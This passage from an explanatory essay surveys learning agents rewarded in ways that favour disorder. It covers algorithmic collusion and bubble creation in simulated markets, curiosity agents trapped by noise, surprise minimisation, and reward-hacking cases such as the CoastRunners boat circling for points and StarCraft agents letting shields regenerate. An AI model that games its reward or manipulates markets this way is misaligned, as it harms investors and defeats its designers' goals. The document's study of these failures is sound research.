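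The algorithms use forms of Q-learning. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, explains that each algorithm keeps a table estimating what every action will earn in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as it learns. After each action, it replaces the old estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the new result. If the old estimate is 10, the new result is 20 and new results have a weight of 0.1, the estimate becomes 11.

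#### Algorithms that only react

Dou, Goldstein and Ji first used a basic algorithm that Goldstein calls reactive because it only responds to past outcomes. Their earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put such algorithms in a market without planned bubbles. If several informed speculators trade heavily on what they know, they move the price against one another and reduce everyone's profit. The algorithms learned to trade less heavily and earned more than competing traders would.

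When there was little random trading in the market, the algorithms colluded through a price-trigger strategy. Each held back while the price stayed within certain limits and traded aggressively if it went beyond them, which punished any algorithm that had stopped holding back. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because early bad luck with aggressive trades had led them to avoid those trades. At intermediate levels they did not collude.

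This made prices less informative and the market less liquid, but the algorithms earned more by trading less, not by creating disorder.

#### Algorithms that plan

In the later experiments, the researchers let the algorithms anticipate how their actions would affect future conditions. These algorithms learned to exaggerate price movements. When the asset's true value rose, they bought heavily at the same time, and the price rose further than the value did. The price-followers bought too. The algorithms then sold their holdings, and the price fell back to the true value. They could also do the reverse, pushing the price below the true value and then buying.

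The algorithms did not communicate, and nobody had told them to create bubbles. Goldstein reports that the price path was more volatile and fragile as a result, and that reactive algorithms did not behave this way. His paper doesn't give the size or frequency of the bubbles. The experiments are therefore good evidence that planning algorithms can discover the scheme, but they don't measure the damage it might do.

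Planning probably matters because speculators must first buy at prices above what the asset is worth, and they recover the money only if followers arrive. A reactive algorithm has to complete the whole sequence by chance many times, in coordination with the others, before it learns to value the first purchases. An algorithm that can anticipate how followers will respond is more likely to find this strategy.

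### When a bubble pays

A small example shows why it matters how strongly followers respond to price. Suppose an asset is worth $100, and each unit anyone buys or sells moves its price by $1. Speculators buy 10 units. For each dollar of that rise, arbitrageurs sell 0.3 units. Followers then buy 0.5 units for each dollar if price-following is strong, or 0.2 if it is weak. Finally, the speculators sell.

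| | Strong price-following | Weak price-following |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 10 units | 100 → 110 | 100 → 110 |
| Arbitrageurs sell 3 units | 110 → 107 | 110 → 107 |
| Followers buy | 107 → 112 | 107 → 109 |
| Speculators sell 10 units | 112 → 102 | 109 → 99 |
| Speculators' profit | 20 | −10 |

With strong following, the speculators buy at an average of 105 and sell at an average of 107. The followers pay an average of 109.50 for 5 units worth 100 each, so they lose 47.50. With weak following, the speculators sell at an average of 104 and lose money, as Friedman would have predicted.

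If the speculators buy x units, the followers buy f units for each dollar of the rise and the arbitrageurs sell d units, the speculators' profit is

f·x² − d·x²

This has the same form as the earlier model of chosen volatility, with a natural level of zero. The price-followers determine the speculators' exposure, and the arbitrageurs provide the resistance. If d is larger than f, the speculators do best by not creating a bubble. If f is larger, doubling their purchases quadruples their profit, and only something outside the formula, such as the followers running out of money, limits the bubble's size.

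Dou reports that the planning algorithms in the experiments settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. This result suggests why the same learning rule could be harmful in one market but not in another. It also suggests that a regulator might do as much good by making arbitrage easier as by changing the algorithms.

#### Why speculators find it hard to cooperate

Several speculators can inflate a larger bubble than one can, but cooperation is difficult for two reasons, which Dou calls time inconsistency and weak punishment.

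Time inconsistency means that a plan suits everyone at the start but no longer does once the bubble is large. Suppose two speculators each buy 5 of the 10 units in the strong-following example. If they sell together, each makes 10. If one sells first, the price falls from 112 to 107 as she sells, and she makes 22.50. The other then sells as it falls from 107 to 102, and loses 2.50. Each therefore wants to sell just before the other, and knows that the other wants the same.

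The threat of punishment ought to deter this, as it does when algorithms hold back from heavy trading. But a speculator can also break the plan early by not joining in the purchases. Without her purchases a large bubble may never form, which would leave the other speculators little to take away from her, so the threat is weakest when it is needed to start the bubble.

The algorithms dealt with both problems through what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which are more complicated than the triggers that supported ordinary collusion. This makes the result more surprising than a demonstration that one large trader can move a price. It is also a reason to doubt that the scheme would last in a market with dozens of changing participants, where the price might fall for many reasons besides cheating.

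### A reward for profit, not for volatility

The algorithms were rewarded for trading profit, with no bonus for volatility. They disturbed the price because doing so drew in followers who would buy from them at a high price. In a market without followers, the same reward would have given them no reason to create a bubble.

The speculators could profit because they knew when the price would turn, as in the scheme that SEBI alleges against Jane Street. Nothing in their reward explicitly favored disorder.

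Other experiments show that much depends on the details of the reward and the market. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), one learner supplies liquidity and another chooses how much to trade, and each tries to maximise the value of its portfolio. Under a broad class of simple learning rules, they keep the price too high without explicit coordination. If each learner holds 10 units, a price of 110 instead of 100 raises its measured wealth by 100, even if it could never sell all 10 at that price. Rewarding wealth on paper can therefore produce a bubble that the learners have no incentive to end.

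Instructions can make a similar difference. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), researchers changed the prompts of all the AI agents in a simulated market. Prompts that encouraged trend-following made bubbles larger. To prevent bubbles, the researchers recommend prompts that tie agents to fundamental value. Agents that follow trends are not exploiting a bubble and may lose money in it. But if enough of them entered a real market, they could provide the strong price-following that makes a bubble profitable for someone else.

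Learning traders can also calm a market. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023) trained reinforcement-learning traders in simulations with different proportions of bubbles. Traders that had seen more bubbles in training were better at suppressing later ones. A regulatory deadline always burst the bubbles in that study, so a trader could learn that high prices would not last. The speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market also knew that the price would come down, but they could profit from pushing it up first.

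### Learning to attack a currency

A bubble takes several steps to pay off. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, tested Q-learning traders in a simpler situation, where a crisis pays at once. Two traders each decide whether to attack a currency that a government has promised to hold at a fixed exchange rate. An attack costs 18. If it succeeds, the attacker receives θ, which represents the pressure on the currency, for a profit of θ − 18. If it fails, she loses the 18. A trader who doesn't attack gets nothing.

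When θ is between 0 and 100, the attack succeeds only if both traders join it. At 100 or more, one trader is enough, and below 0 even a joint attack fails. If θ is 50, each trader makes 32 if both attack, but a trader who attacks alone loses 18. Each trader's best choice is therefore to do what the other does. Economists call such a crisis self-fulfilling, because it happens if people expect it.

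A trader who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back expects to make θ/2 − 18 by attacking, which is positive when θ is above 36. Yang ran 1,000 simulations for each fixed value of θ, and the algorithms' behavior was consistent with this threshold. They rarely settled on a joint attack when θ was below 36 and almost always did when it was well above. In a similar experiment with people by Kim and Palfrey, only about 12% of attempts ended in a joint attack.

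#### Algorithms compared with people

Yang then made θ vary from round to round, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, and gave each trader only a noisy private signal of it. The algorithms learned to attack when the signal exceeded a threshold. A lower threshold means more attacks. Yang compared the thresholds with those that economic theory predicts and those of human subjects in a 2020 experiment by Szkup and Trevino:

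| Standard deviation of the signal's noise | Algorithms | People | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 22.1 | 35.9 |
| 1 | 35.6 | 27.6 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 40.2 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 35.8 | 18.3 |

The algorithms attacked less readily than people when signals were accurate and more readily when they were inaccurate. Yang concludes that algorithms are more likely than people to cause a self-fulfilling crisis when uncertainty about the economy is high.

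That conclusion depends heavily on how fast the algorithms learn. In the table, each new result carries a weight of 1% in the algorithm's estimate. With the noisiest signals, Yang's figures show the threshold rising from 26.8 to 37.2 if the weight is 5%, and to 63.2 if it is 10%. The human threshold was 35.8, so the slow learners attacked more readily than people and the faster ones less readily. Faster learners average over fewer results, so they are more likely to stop attacking after a few failures.

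Yang also reports that when both traders saw the same irrelevant random number instead of a signal, they attacked regardless of the number. He takes this as evidence that algorithms mistake noise for information and coordinate on it. A simpler explanation is that attacking was the right choice, so an algorithm that ignored the number would have done the same. With no useful information about θ, a trader who always attacks makes an average of about 36 a round if the other trader always attacks too, and about 2 if the other never does.

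The experiment shows that algorithms can learn to cause a crisis together without communicating. They also don't need to plan, because every round is separate and the payoff is immediate. But the attack was easy to discover, because it was one of only two actions Yang gave the algorithms. Real traders have far more options, and a learner would have to find the profitable attack among many trades that lose money.

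### Whether simulated results carry over to real markets

Goldstein argues that such experiments avoid a common weakness of laboratory research, which is that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a market. Algorithms, he says, "do not know the difference between the two". He considers the results quite credible as evidence about real markets. His slides for the same talk (Goldstein, 2026) are more cautious, describing the experiments as "less subject to external validity concerns" than those with human subjects.

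He is right about one kind of error. A researcher can test the very program that a firm might use, whereas a student who plays a trader in a laboratory is only a stand-in for one. A table of estimates also can't try to please the experimenter. (A trading agent built on a large language model might well recognise a simulated market, so the point doesn't cover every kind of AI trader.)

But an algorithm's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its program, and in these experiments the researcher invents both. In the experiments by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, algorithms colluded at some levels of random trading and not at others. Changing a single learning parameter made Yang's algorithms more or less aggressive than people. If results vary this much within a simulation, nobody can assume that they will hold in a real market without first measuring that market's conditions.

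Learning time is another difficulty. In Yang's main experiments, the chance that an algorithm tries a random action falls below 1% only after about 460,000 rounds. At one round per trading day, that would take more than 1,800 years. At one round per second, it would take about 20 trading days. An algorithm trading in a real market might therefore discover a scheme that lasts seconds, but it could hardly discover a bubble that lasts weeks. It would have to practise first in a simulator, where it would learn how the simulated price-followers behave.

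Real price-followers might behave differently from those in the example, who lose money in every bubble. Some would presumably give up or change their methods. Goldstein's slides also suggest that human traders may often keep an advantage over algorithms because they have other sources of information. Some could spot a bubble and trade against it, which would add to the resistance. But people have kept chasing rising prices through many bubbles, so it would be unwise to rely on them to stop.

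*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) uses a more realistic market, in which returns are as predictable as real ones and prices respond to the algorithms' own trades. It compares algorithms trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables, with a trader that already knows how the market works. The algorithms learned the right kind of strategy, but when many traded together, they interfered with one another's learning and so fell short of the ideal. Gufler and colleagues urge caution about extrapolating from such simulations.

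The simulations make it credible that a profit-seeking learner could discover by itself how to destabilise a market. They provide much less evidence about how often this would happen, and almost none about whether it would still be profitable under a firm's usual limits on losses and position sizes.

### How far autonomous trading has spread

Computers have traded by themselves for decades, but mostly using strategies that people chose. Hall's argument concerns algorithms that find their own strategies. In his 2024 speech, Hall cited a survey by the Dutch market regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money widely used machine learning, but mainly simple statistical methods to predict short-term price movements. He understood that some firms also used deep learning to look for trading signals, which they then fed into more predictable programs.

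In April 2025 the Bank of England wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. Reinforcement learning was already used in narrower roles in some markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* mentions a Nasdaq order type that relies on it. That order type adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade, but does not decide what to buy.

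Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported on 27 November that increasingly autonomous systems were spreading across payments, trading and investment services. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that these systems could amplify volatility if many responded to similar information. It did not report that any had created a bubble or made a crisis worse on purpose.

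The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they could not easily connect a suspicious price movement with a learning program. Regulators investigating collusion also tend to look for messages between traders or evidence of intent, and the algorithms in his experiments coordinated without either.

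Hall proposed that firms train trading algorithms to follow the regulator's rule book, test them alongside other algorithms in simulated markets, and look for signs that they would amplify a shock. He also wanted tests of whether an algorithm follows the rules or has only learned to avoid being caught. Human managers would remain responsible, with limits on losses and a way to switch the algorithm off.

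The Bank has since begun to explore such switches for the whole market, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch could stop an algorithm like Flo from selling into a crash. But if it also stopped algorithms that were buying, it would remove some of the demand that keeps the price from falling further.

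## Curious agents and the noisy television

Dou, Goldstein and Ji rewarded their trading algorithms for profit, and the algorithms disturbed prices only as a means to it. Some other learning programs earn reward directly for encountering things they can't predict. Their designers want to encourage exploration, not disorder, because a program that earns reward only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance, and then it has no reward to learn from.

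### Rewarding an agent for being wrong

A curious agent of this kind has a model that predicts what the agent will see next, given what it sees now and the action it has chosen. After acting, the agent earns an intrinsic reward equal to the prediction error, usually squared. The model keeps training on what the agent sees, so familiar places become predictable and stop earning reward, and the agent moves on to unfamiliar ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a reward in 1991.

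In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested how much an agent could learn from this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Although the agents weren't rewarded for their scores, they outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the model represented the screen. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels.

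Breakout shows how this can happen. The player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore learned to stay alive, although it got no direct reward for surviving. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in many games because their designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

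### Errors that never go away

Suppose an agent predicts a number and receives a reward equal to the square of its error. In one room, the number is always 8. The agent first guesses 0, and after each visit it moves its guess halfway to 8. In another room, a screen shows 0 or 8 with equal probability. The best guess there is 4, which is wrong by 4 every time.

| Visit | Guess in the first room | Reward in the first room | Reward at the screen |
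|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 16 |

The agent can earn only about 85 in total from the first room, however often it returns. The screen gives more than that in six visits and keeps giving rewards indefinitely. An agent that gives enough weight to later rewards should go to the screen and stay there.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a television that shows static. They call the agent's uncertainty about the first room epistemic, or reducible, because more experience removes it. Its uncertainty about the screen is aleatoric, or irreducible. A reward for prediction error increases with both kinds. In the earlier model of chosen volatility, an agent with this reward has an exposure of 1 to anything truly random, because the average squared error of the best guess is the variance.

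In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out two other sources of prediction error. The model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may fail to find the best predictions the model could make. A regular machine can therefore attract a curious agent as strongly as static does if the agent's model can't learn the pattern.

### A television in a maze

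Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-television problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they built an environment to test for it. The environment was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal. Agents that also earned reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

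The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. They compared two kinds of curious agent whose models predicted different features of the images. One used random features, which are the output of a neural network with fixed random weights. The other used inverse dynamics features, which come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This network tends to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect and discard the rest.

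The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly with the television in the maze, though some reached it consistently after long enough training. The incentive to play with the television was therefore strong, but the task reward could eventually outweigh it.

This agent could influence the disorder as well as be exposed to it, because it could bring up a new random picture at any time. The only drawback of changing the channel was losing time it could have spent exploring. With only five actions to try, the agent was also almost certain to discover that it could change the channel. However, the researchers measured how often the agents reached the goal, which is only indirect evidence of how often they changed the channel.

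### Watching disorder and triggering it

A curious agent can also seek out randomness it cannot create. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit, whatever the agent did. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error soon spent all its time in the right half. After 35,000 steps, its model had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns, about the same as if it had predicted mid-gray for every pixel.

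That agent moved to where the disorder already was, as Oi's firm might open a branch in a more volatile market. It didn't make anything more random, since the right half of the grid would have been just as noisy if the agent had been unable to move.

The Atari game Bank Heist provides better evidence of agents triggering disorder. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car enters another maze, the banks move to random places. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found that an agent with only a curiosity reward drove in and out of the mazes endlessly while dropping dynamite. Its model couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

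The agent found a source of randomness in the game's ordinary rules and kept setting it off, even though nobody had added a television. Its actions changed the game world, whereas changing a channel changes only a picture. It covered much less of the maze but still scored well, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought it was playing skilfully.

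Another agent magnified a small amount of existing randomness. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a solution. An extra step matters much more at the boundary between rooms than in the middle of one, because it determines which room the agent sees next. The agent could therefore keep its prediction error high by staying near the boundary.

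In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du tested agents with both kinds of noise in a three-dimensional maze. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels at every step. In another, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The performance of earlier exploration methods dropped more when the agent could trigger the noise. But agents could stand still anywhere and had to go to the middle room to see the wall, so this doesn't prove that curious agents prefer disorder they create.

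### Dancing with skulls

In random network distillation, the method that gives the second paper by Burda and colleagues its name, a fixed network with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so its error measures novelty. The agent doesn't have to predict what happens next, and the right answer for a given image never changes, so the randomness of events isn't part of the prediction problem. With this reward added to the game's own, an agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 400 for the agent that went back and forth between rooms.

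Once the better agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, went in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls". They suggested that dangerous situations may remain novel because an agent seldom gets into them and survives.

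This is risk-taking rather than causing disorder, since the skull moves the same way whether or not the agent jumps over it. The reward design may have contributed. The researchers let curiosity rewards from later games count in full, so a game over only delayed the agent's curiosity rewards while it replayed the beginning. They chose this because an agent that loses all future reward when it dies may become too cautious to explore.

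### Removing the reward for noise

Inverse dynamics features were meant to solve the noisy-television problem by making the agent predict only what it can affect. If a television changes by itself, its picture contains no clue about the agent's last action, so training doesn't encourage the network to encode the picture, and the agent isn't rewarded for watching it. But if the agent has a remote control, a new picture reveals that it pressed the button, so training does encourage the network to encode the picture. The agent still can't predict which picture will come next, so it is still rewarded for causing disorder.

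Random network distillation has a different weakness. Its novelty bonus fades when a screen repeats a few pictures, but stays high when the screen keeps showing new ones. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an action that brought up varied photographs could trap an agent using this method. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent that learned to reach a set goal. Its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent, so watching noise doesn't always ruin performance.

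#### Subtracting the noise

An agent can also estimate how much of its error is irreducible and subtract it. In the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the model predicts both the next image and the variance of its own error, and the reward is

(error)² − η × (predicted variance)

where η sets how much noise to subtract. In the numerical example, with η equal to 1 and a correct variance of 16, the screen would pay nothing on average and the first room would pay as before. In a small grid world, the researchers let an action fill about half of the agent's view with random values. This greatly reduced the number of places that an ordinary curious agent visited, but hardly affected theirs. Their agent also escaped the trap in Bank Heist. It explored more of the maze and scored fewer points.

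The repair depends on a good estimate of the variance. If the agent estimated it at 12 instead of 16, the screen would still give a reward of 4 per visit, more than the first room gives from the fourth visit on. The researchers acknowledge that their model may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, and that its estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs them.

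Several models can do the same job without estimating the noise. Once they have all seen enough of the random screen, they will all guess 4, so an agent rewarded for their disagreement earns nothing there. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three grid-world tasks with noise that depended on the agent's actions. Agents using random network distillation or inverse dynamics features almost stopped completing the tasks. Only the two methods that relied on disagreement alone still completed them often enough to be useful.

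#### Rewarding progress

Learning-progress methods reward the agent for improving its predictions. In the first room of the example, the squared error falls by 48 after the first visit, then by 12, then by 3. At the screen, the agent's best guess never improves, so the agent gets no reward.

Progress is hard to measure because an agent can improve on the picture it has just seen while getting worse at predicting the next one. Suppose the agent guesses 4, sees 8 on the screen and moves its guess to 5. Its squared error on that picture falls from 16 to 9, but its average squared error on the next picture rises from 16 to 17. Bhaskara and Wang tested a reward for this kind of one-step improvement in their grid. The rewarded agent's model ended with an average error of 2.94 on the fixed patterns, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

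The results improved with a second network that learned how much error would remain on each cell after training. The agent received reward only for error above that level, and the final error was 1.86. An agent that knew the true noise level reached 1.74.

Hou and colleagues also use a second network, but theirs predicts how large the previous version of the model's error would have been on average. The reward is that prediction minus the current model's error, with both on a logarithmic scale. They compared it with other repairs in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. An extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited:

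| What the agent's reward depends on | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error on what the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row shows that the method meant to ignore what the agent can't affect does much worse when the agent has a remote control. Learning progress lost the least, but it was the best method only when there was noise. Its lead over disagreement is also uncertain, because each method had five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely. The drop for disagreement suggests that the models' predictions about noise take time to converge, and an agent can waste many steps before they do.

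In the three-dimensional maze, the learning-progress agent visited an average of 1,348 of 2,176 places across the noisy and noise-free versions, 7.6% more than the next best method. Another method did slightly better in the noise-free version.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, limit how much any such bonus can pay. They keep a running score φ of the agent's whole experience, such as how many places it has seen, and pay a bonus of

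γ × φ(now) − φ(before)

where γ is the discount factor. They prove that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, no learning method can settle on a policy that maximises the total including the bonus but fails to maximise the real task reward. If φ added up all the agent's prediction errors but stopped at 100, the screen could pay at most 100 in total, ignoring discounting. The agent might still waste time there before reaching the limit.

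These repairs greatly reduce the motive to create noise, but an agent rewarded for learning progress could still gain from changing its surroundings if that kept supplying new patterns to learn. Similarly, an agent rewarded for solving problems could gain from new problems.

### Agents that reduce surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reverses the reward, so that the agent earns more for familiar situations than for surprising ones. The agent estimates each situation's probability from what it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the logarithm of that probability. If it has spent eight of the episode's first ten steps in one situation and two in another, the first earns about −0.22 and the second about −1.61. Each return to the first also makes it more familiar, and so more rewarding.

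This gives the agent a negative exposure to disorder, like that of the agents in the earlier model that push volatility below its natural level. Berseth and colleagues tested it in unstable environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, random blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. After training, the agent cleared rows almost perfectly and stopped losing, although it received no reward for either. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

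Agents rewarded for novelty did the opposite in the same environments. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. The humanoids jumped off the cliff, which made their falls more varied and more frequent. These agents made their surroundings more disorderly without a television or special button.

The researchers also compared how varied a range of situations each agent met, relative to an agent acting at random. Positive numbers mean more variety:

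| Game | Agent rewarded for novelty | Agent rewarded for low surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, dodging fireballs | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 |

In Tetris and Doom, the novelty-seeking agent encountered hardly more variety than the random one because the games were already varied. In the last two games, it encountered much more than the random agent. An agent that gains from disorder may have less reason to create it in a world that is already chaotic. But the figures measure the variety agents encountered, and an agent can encounter more variety by exploring, without creating any disorder.

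A reward for low surprise can also help with practical tasks. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds a small amount of this reward to the ordinary reward of a simulated controller that sets energy prices. Energy use was steadier than with the ordinary reward alone.

### Hiding from the world

An agent can reduce surprise by calming its surroundings or avoiding them. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise in a static world. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent that stares at a wall. They argue that a penalty for surprise helps where unpredictable things tend to be dangerous, but can stop an agent from exploring a safe world.

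Researchers call such a refuge a dark room. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) defines it as a state in which the agent's observations have minimal entropy, meaning they are as predictable as possible. *Information is Power* (2021) includes a test with a literal dark room next to a room full of moving particles. The agent could stop the particles, but under the SMiRL reward it often hid in the dark room and left them moving.

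The Tetris player always saw the whole board, so it couldn't hide and could avoid surprise only by calming the board. In another test by Berseth and colleagues, enemies chased the agent through a haunted house, and the best it could do was find a room they couldn't enter. It needed an extra reward for exploring to find the room, and it accepted more surprise while it searched for the door. Reaching the room made it safe but didn't make the enemies any calmer.

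*Information is Power* proposes rewarding an agent for being certain about the whole environment, including the parts it can't see. An agent in the dark room doesn't know where the particles are, so hiding there no longer earns it much reward. It has a reason to find the particles and stop them, since a moving particle's position becomes uncertain again as soon as the agent looks away. An agent rewarded only for gaining information found and watched the particles but didn't stop them.

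## Agents paid to repair what they can break

An agent rewarded each time it removes disorder can gain by creating more disorder to remove. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, imagine a vacuum-cleaning robot whose designers judge it by how much dirt it cleans up in a shift. In a footnote they warn that a clever robot would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They recommend measuring how clean the floor is instead, though they admit that this is harder than weighing the dirt.

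### What the loop is worth

Suppose the robot earns 1 for collecting a pile of dirt and nothing for any other action, and it can dump the pile out again for free. Its discount factor is 0.9. If it starts on a clean floor and alternates between dumping and collecting, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.7

A robot that leaves the floor clean earns 0.

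If the robot receives a penalty of c for dumping, the loop's discounted return is (0.9 − c)/0.19, which is positive whenever c is below 0.9. A myopic robot, with a discount factor of 0, would never dump dirt, because the reward for collecting it comes a step later.

The robot is like the mechanic who earns 50 per repair, except that it can also make the mess it is paid to clean up. Its pay is proportional to the dirt it collects but convex in the change in the floor's condition, because it gains when it makes the floor cleaner and loses nothing when the floor gets dirtier. The payoff resembles a call option on that change with a strike price of zero. The robot earns more from a floor that swings between clean and dirty than from one that stays the same, and more from large swings than from small ones. Unlike an agent rewarded for surprise, it earns just as much from swings it can predict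 perfectly.

### A fire crew in Sicily

In August 2017, Italian police accused 15 volunteer firefighters in the province of Ragusa, Sicily, of creating their own work. The volunteers all belonged to one squad and were paid only when they went out on a call, according to the Polizia di Stato, the national police. ANSA's *Volunteer firefighters accused of arson (2)* (2017) put the rate at around 10 euros an hour. The squad stood out because it had answered 120 calls while another squad answered 40. If each call lasted two hours, a volunteer who went on all 80 extra calls would have made about 1,600 euros.

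Police said that members of the squad had made false emergency calls, asked relatives and friends to make others, and set fire to rubbish bins and land. The false calls often reported stray animals. Nobody could disprove such a report, since the animal might have wandered off. The crew also didn't have to account for any water. Fires were far more dangerous, but the crew earned more from bigger ones because they took longer to put out.

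Investigators put GPS trackers on the fire engines and the suspects' cars. They said the squad's leader would drive away during a shift, start a fire or report a false one, and return to the station to wait for the call. According to the police, nearly all the suspects admitted their part when questioned. All 15 were under investigation for fraud, but only some for arson, and these were accusations rather than court findings.

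If the police were right, the squad had both influence and exposure, and its members easily worked out how to profit from them. They also found that they didn't always need a fire, because a false call paid as much as a real one of the same length. Similarly, buying a few options could raise the VIX without making the stock market more volatile. Paying the volunteers for time on duty, whether or not anyone called, would have removed the motive for setting fires and for making false calls.

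### Learning programs that keep the work coming

Some real learning programs have found loops similar to the imaginary cleaning robot's. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that maximising the score would lead the agent to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

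This only partly matches the cleaning robot, because the game put the targets back and the boat never had to create what it earned points for removing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour, suggests that the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon.

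They also describe a closer match from the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers of a training environment rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health and shields. Some enemies' shields regenerated, and agents that could have destroyed those enemies let the shields recover and then damaged them again. If a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, an agent earns 150 for killing it immediately but 250 for stripping its shield three times first. The agents still didn't restore the shields themselves, but they kept the enemy alive so that the shields would come back, and the mechanic has the same reason not to let a machine break beyond repair.

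In another early case, the learner did reverse its own work. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported rewarding a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each time it rode away, it gave itself more distance to cover towards the goal.

### Charging for the damage

The bicycle's designers had added a bonus to help it learn, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses can't create loops of this kind. The designer gives each state of the world a value, called its potential, and every move then earns

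γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose a clean floor has a potential of 1 and a dirty floor has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, dumping dirt earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and collecting it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving a clean floor clean earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The table compares a robot that dumps and collects with one that keeps the floor clean, counting only this bonus:

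| Step | Bonus for looping | Discounted | Bonus for staying clean | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.656 | −0.1 | −0.073 |
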